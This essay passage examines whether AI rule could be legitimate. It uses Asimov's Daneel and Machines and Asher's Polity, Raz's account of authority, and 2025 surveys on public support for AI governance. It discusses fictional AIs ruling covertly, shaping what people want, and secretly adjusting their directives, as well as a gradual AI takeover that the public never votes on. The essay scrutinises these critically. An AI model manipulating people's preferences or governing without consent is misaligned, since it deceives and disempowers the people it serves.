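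Suppose such a vote took place and nine people in ten chose the AIs. This would be impressive unless the AIs had taught the voters what to want. People often stop wanting what they can't have, like Aesop's fox, who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. A government that runs the schools and the news can encourage this. In his later political writings, Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a ruler should not count in the ruler's favour if the ruler's power produced it.

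Applied strictly, this would discount the support for almost every government, since all states educate children. A fairer test is whether people would keep their opinion after learning how they came to hold it. A politician on Trantor who discovered that Daneel had made him more trusting would have good reason to reconsider. Masada's rebels, by contrast, hoped for the Polity while living under a Theocracy that had every reason to discourage that hope, so the AIs can't have produced most of it. Their hope is better evidence in the Polity's favour than the contentment of people who grew up inside it.

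### Raz's case for obeying an expert

The best case for accepting rulers like these doesn't depend on consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgment. A pilot, for example, already has a reason to avoid other aircraft. The air traffic controller can see all of them and the pilot can't, so the pilot does better by obeying, even without having voted for the controller. Similarly, a Polity citizen who can't judge the dangers of a runcible has a reason to follow Earth Central's safety rules, even if she wishes the Quiet War had never happened.

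This does little to justify hidden rulers. Daneel gives most people no directives, so they can't do better by following them. The Machines do give directives, but Calvin believes they adjust them to allow for disobedience. If a steel director always makes a tenth more than he is told to, the Machine will tell him to make 181,818 tons when the world needs 200,000. If he then obeyed, the world would be short of steel. Villafranca, if he was telling the truth, obeyed the Machine and lost his position on the canal project.

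Raz also limited the authority of rulers who govern openly. He held that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. An AI that could perfectly predict how marriages would turn out would still have no authority to choose anyone's husband.

Whole societies seem to have matters of this kind too. Calvin's choice between a pastoral life, great cities, a caste system and anarchy looks like one because, unlike a steel quota, it is largely a choice about what sort of people to be. War is harder to place. People have a strong claim to decide whether they will fight and die, but a wrong decision about the prador could have got everyone eaten, including children too young to vote. Getting the answer right matters more when a mistake would harm others so badly.

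Rost points out that, on Raz's account, people must be able to judge an authority's record, though they don't need to understand its reasoning. Pilots, for example, know that controllers very rarely let planes collide. Polity citizens can see that the hospitals work, but not whether their ruler is secretly helping an enemy. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's warning that expertise doesn't by itself give someone the right to command. A doctor may know what a diabetic patient should eat and still have no right to control his diet.

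### Would people welcome better rulers?

Asher assumes that people would consent to AI rule, out of contempt for their human leaders and because life under the AIs is comfortable. Several recent surveys have covered a similar question.

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes an American poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market group. According to The Washington Times (2025), the poll asked whether voters would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" if AI continued to improve. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in Britain and Japan about uses of AI in politics over the next few years. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, asked respondents how they would most like their communities to make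 decisions.

| Survey | Who answered | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | An advanced AI controls most public policy decisions | 41% for, 49% against |
| Pickering and colleagues | 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Average support, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete): UK 1.40, Japan 2.21 |
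| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | An AI makes community decisions on people's behalf | 3.7% chose this |

Age explains some of the difference, since older people in both Britain and Japan were less willing to let AI decide. But two thirds of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents were under 35, and they hardly ever chose an AI ruler. They had better options, and nearly half preferred an AI that would help them understand the issues and let them decide for themselves. The American poll offered only a yes or no to replacing most lawmakers, so some of the 41 per cent may have been voting against the lawmakers.

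The Collective Intelligence Project also tested Asher's premise almost directly. About 37 per cent of its respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Yet 66 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans. One explanation many of them endorsed was that people should decide because they have to live with the result.

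Distrust of human leaders doesn't clearly increase support for AI in government either. Pickering and colleagues found that Japanese respondents who trusted their government more were more willing to let AI make decisions. In Britain, trust had no clear link to that willingness, but people who trusted the government more were more supportive of AI that advises members of parliament. People who think the government is dishonest may expect it to misuse AI as well.

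The part of Asher's premise about comfort has better support. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how officials or AI might handle taxes, welfare claims and bail. When the description stressed the benefits of AI, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people also felt more strongly that they were losing control. Adding a warning that the state would come to depend on AI increased that feeling much more, with about 82 per cent reporting a sense of lost control, against 45 per cent of those who read about human officials.

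Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which AI wins people over by serving them well and they later notice what they have given up. Asher expects people not to mind the loss. If Wuttke and colleagues are right, people may object only once the state can no longer manage without AI. Until then, an observer could easily mistake their acquiescence for contentment.

We can't tell from these surveys which will happen, because none of the respondents has lived under an AI government, and they may have imagined quite different machines. A large majority in favour would not amount to consent, since answering a pollster binds nobody and the minority would still have refused. People might also not resist AI rule even if a large majority told pollsters they opposed it. Asher's AIs took over gradually, so the public never faced a single question about AI rule. The Collective Intelligence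 Project found that 31 per cent of people would be comfortable letting an AI write their arguments for a community decision, 27 per cent would let it present them, and 10 per cent would let it attend the meeting in their place. People could go from the first of these to the last over some years without anyone asking them whether an AI should govern.
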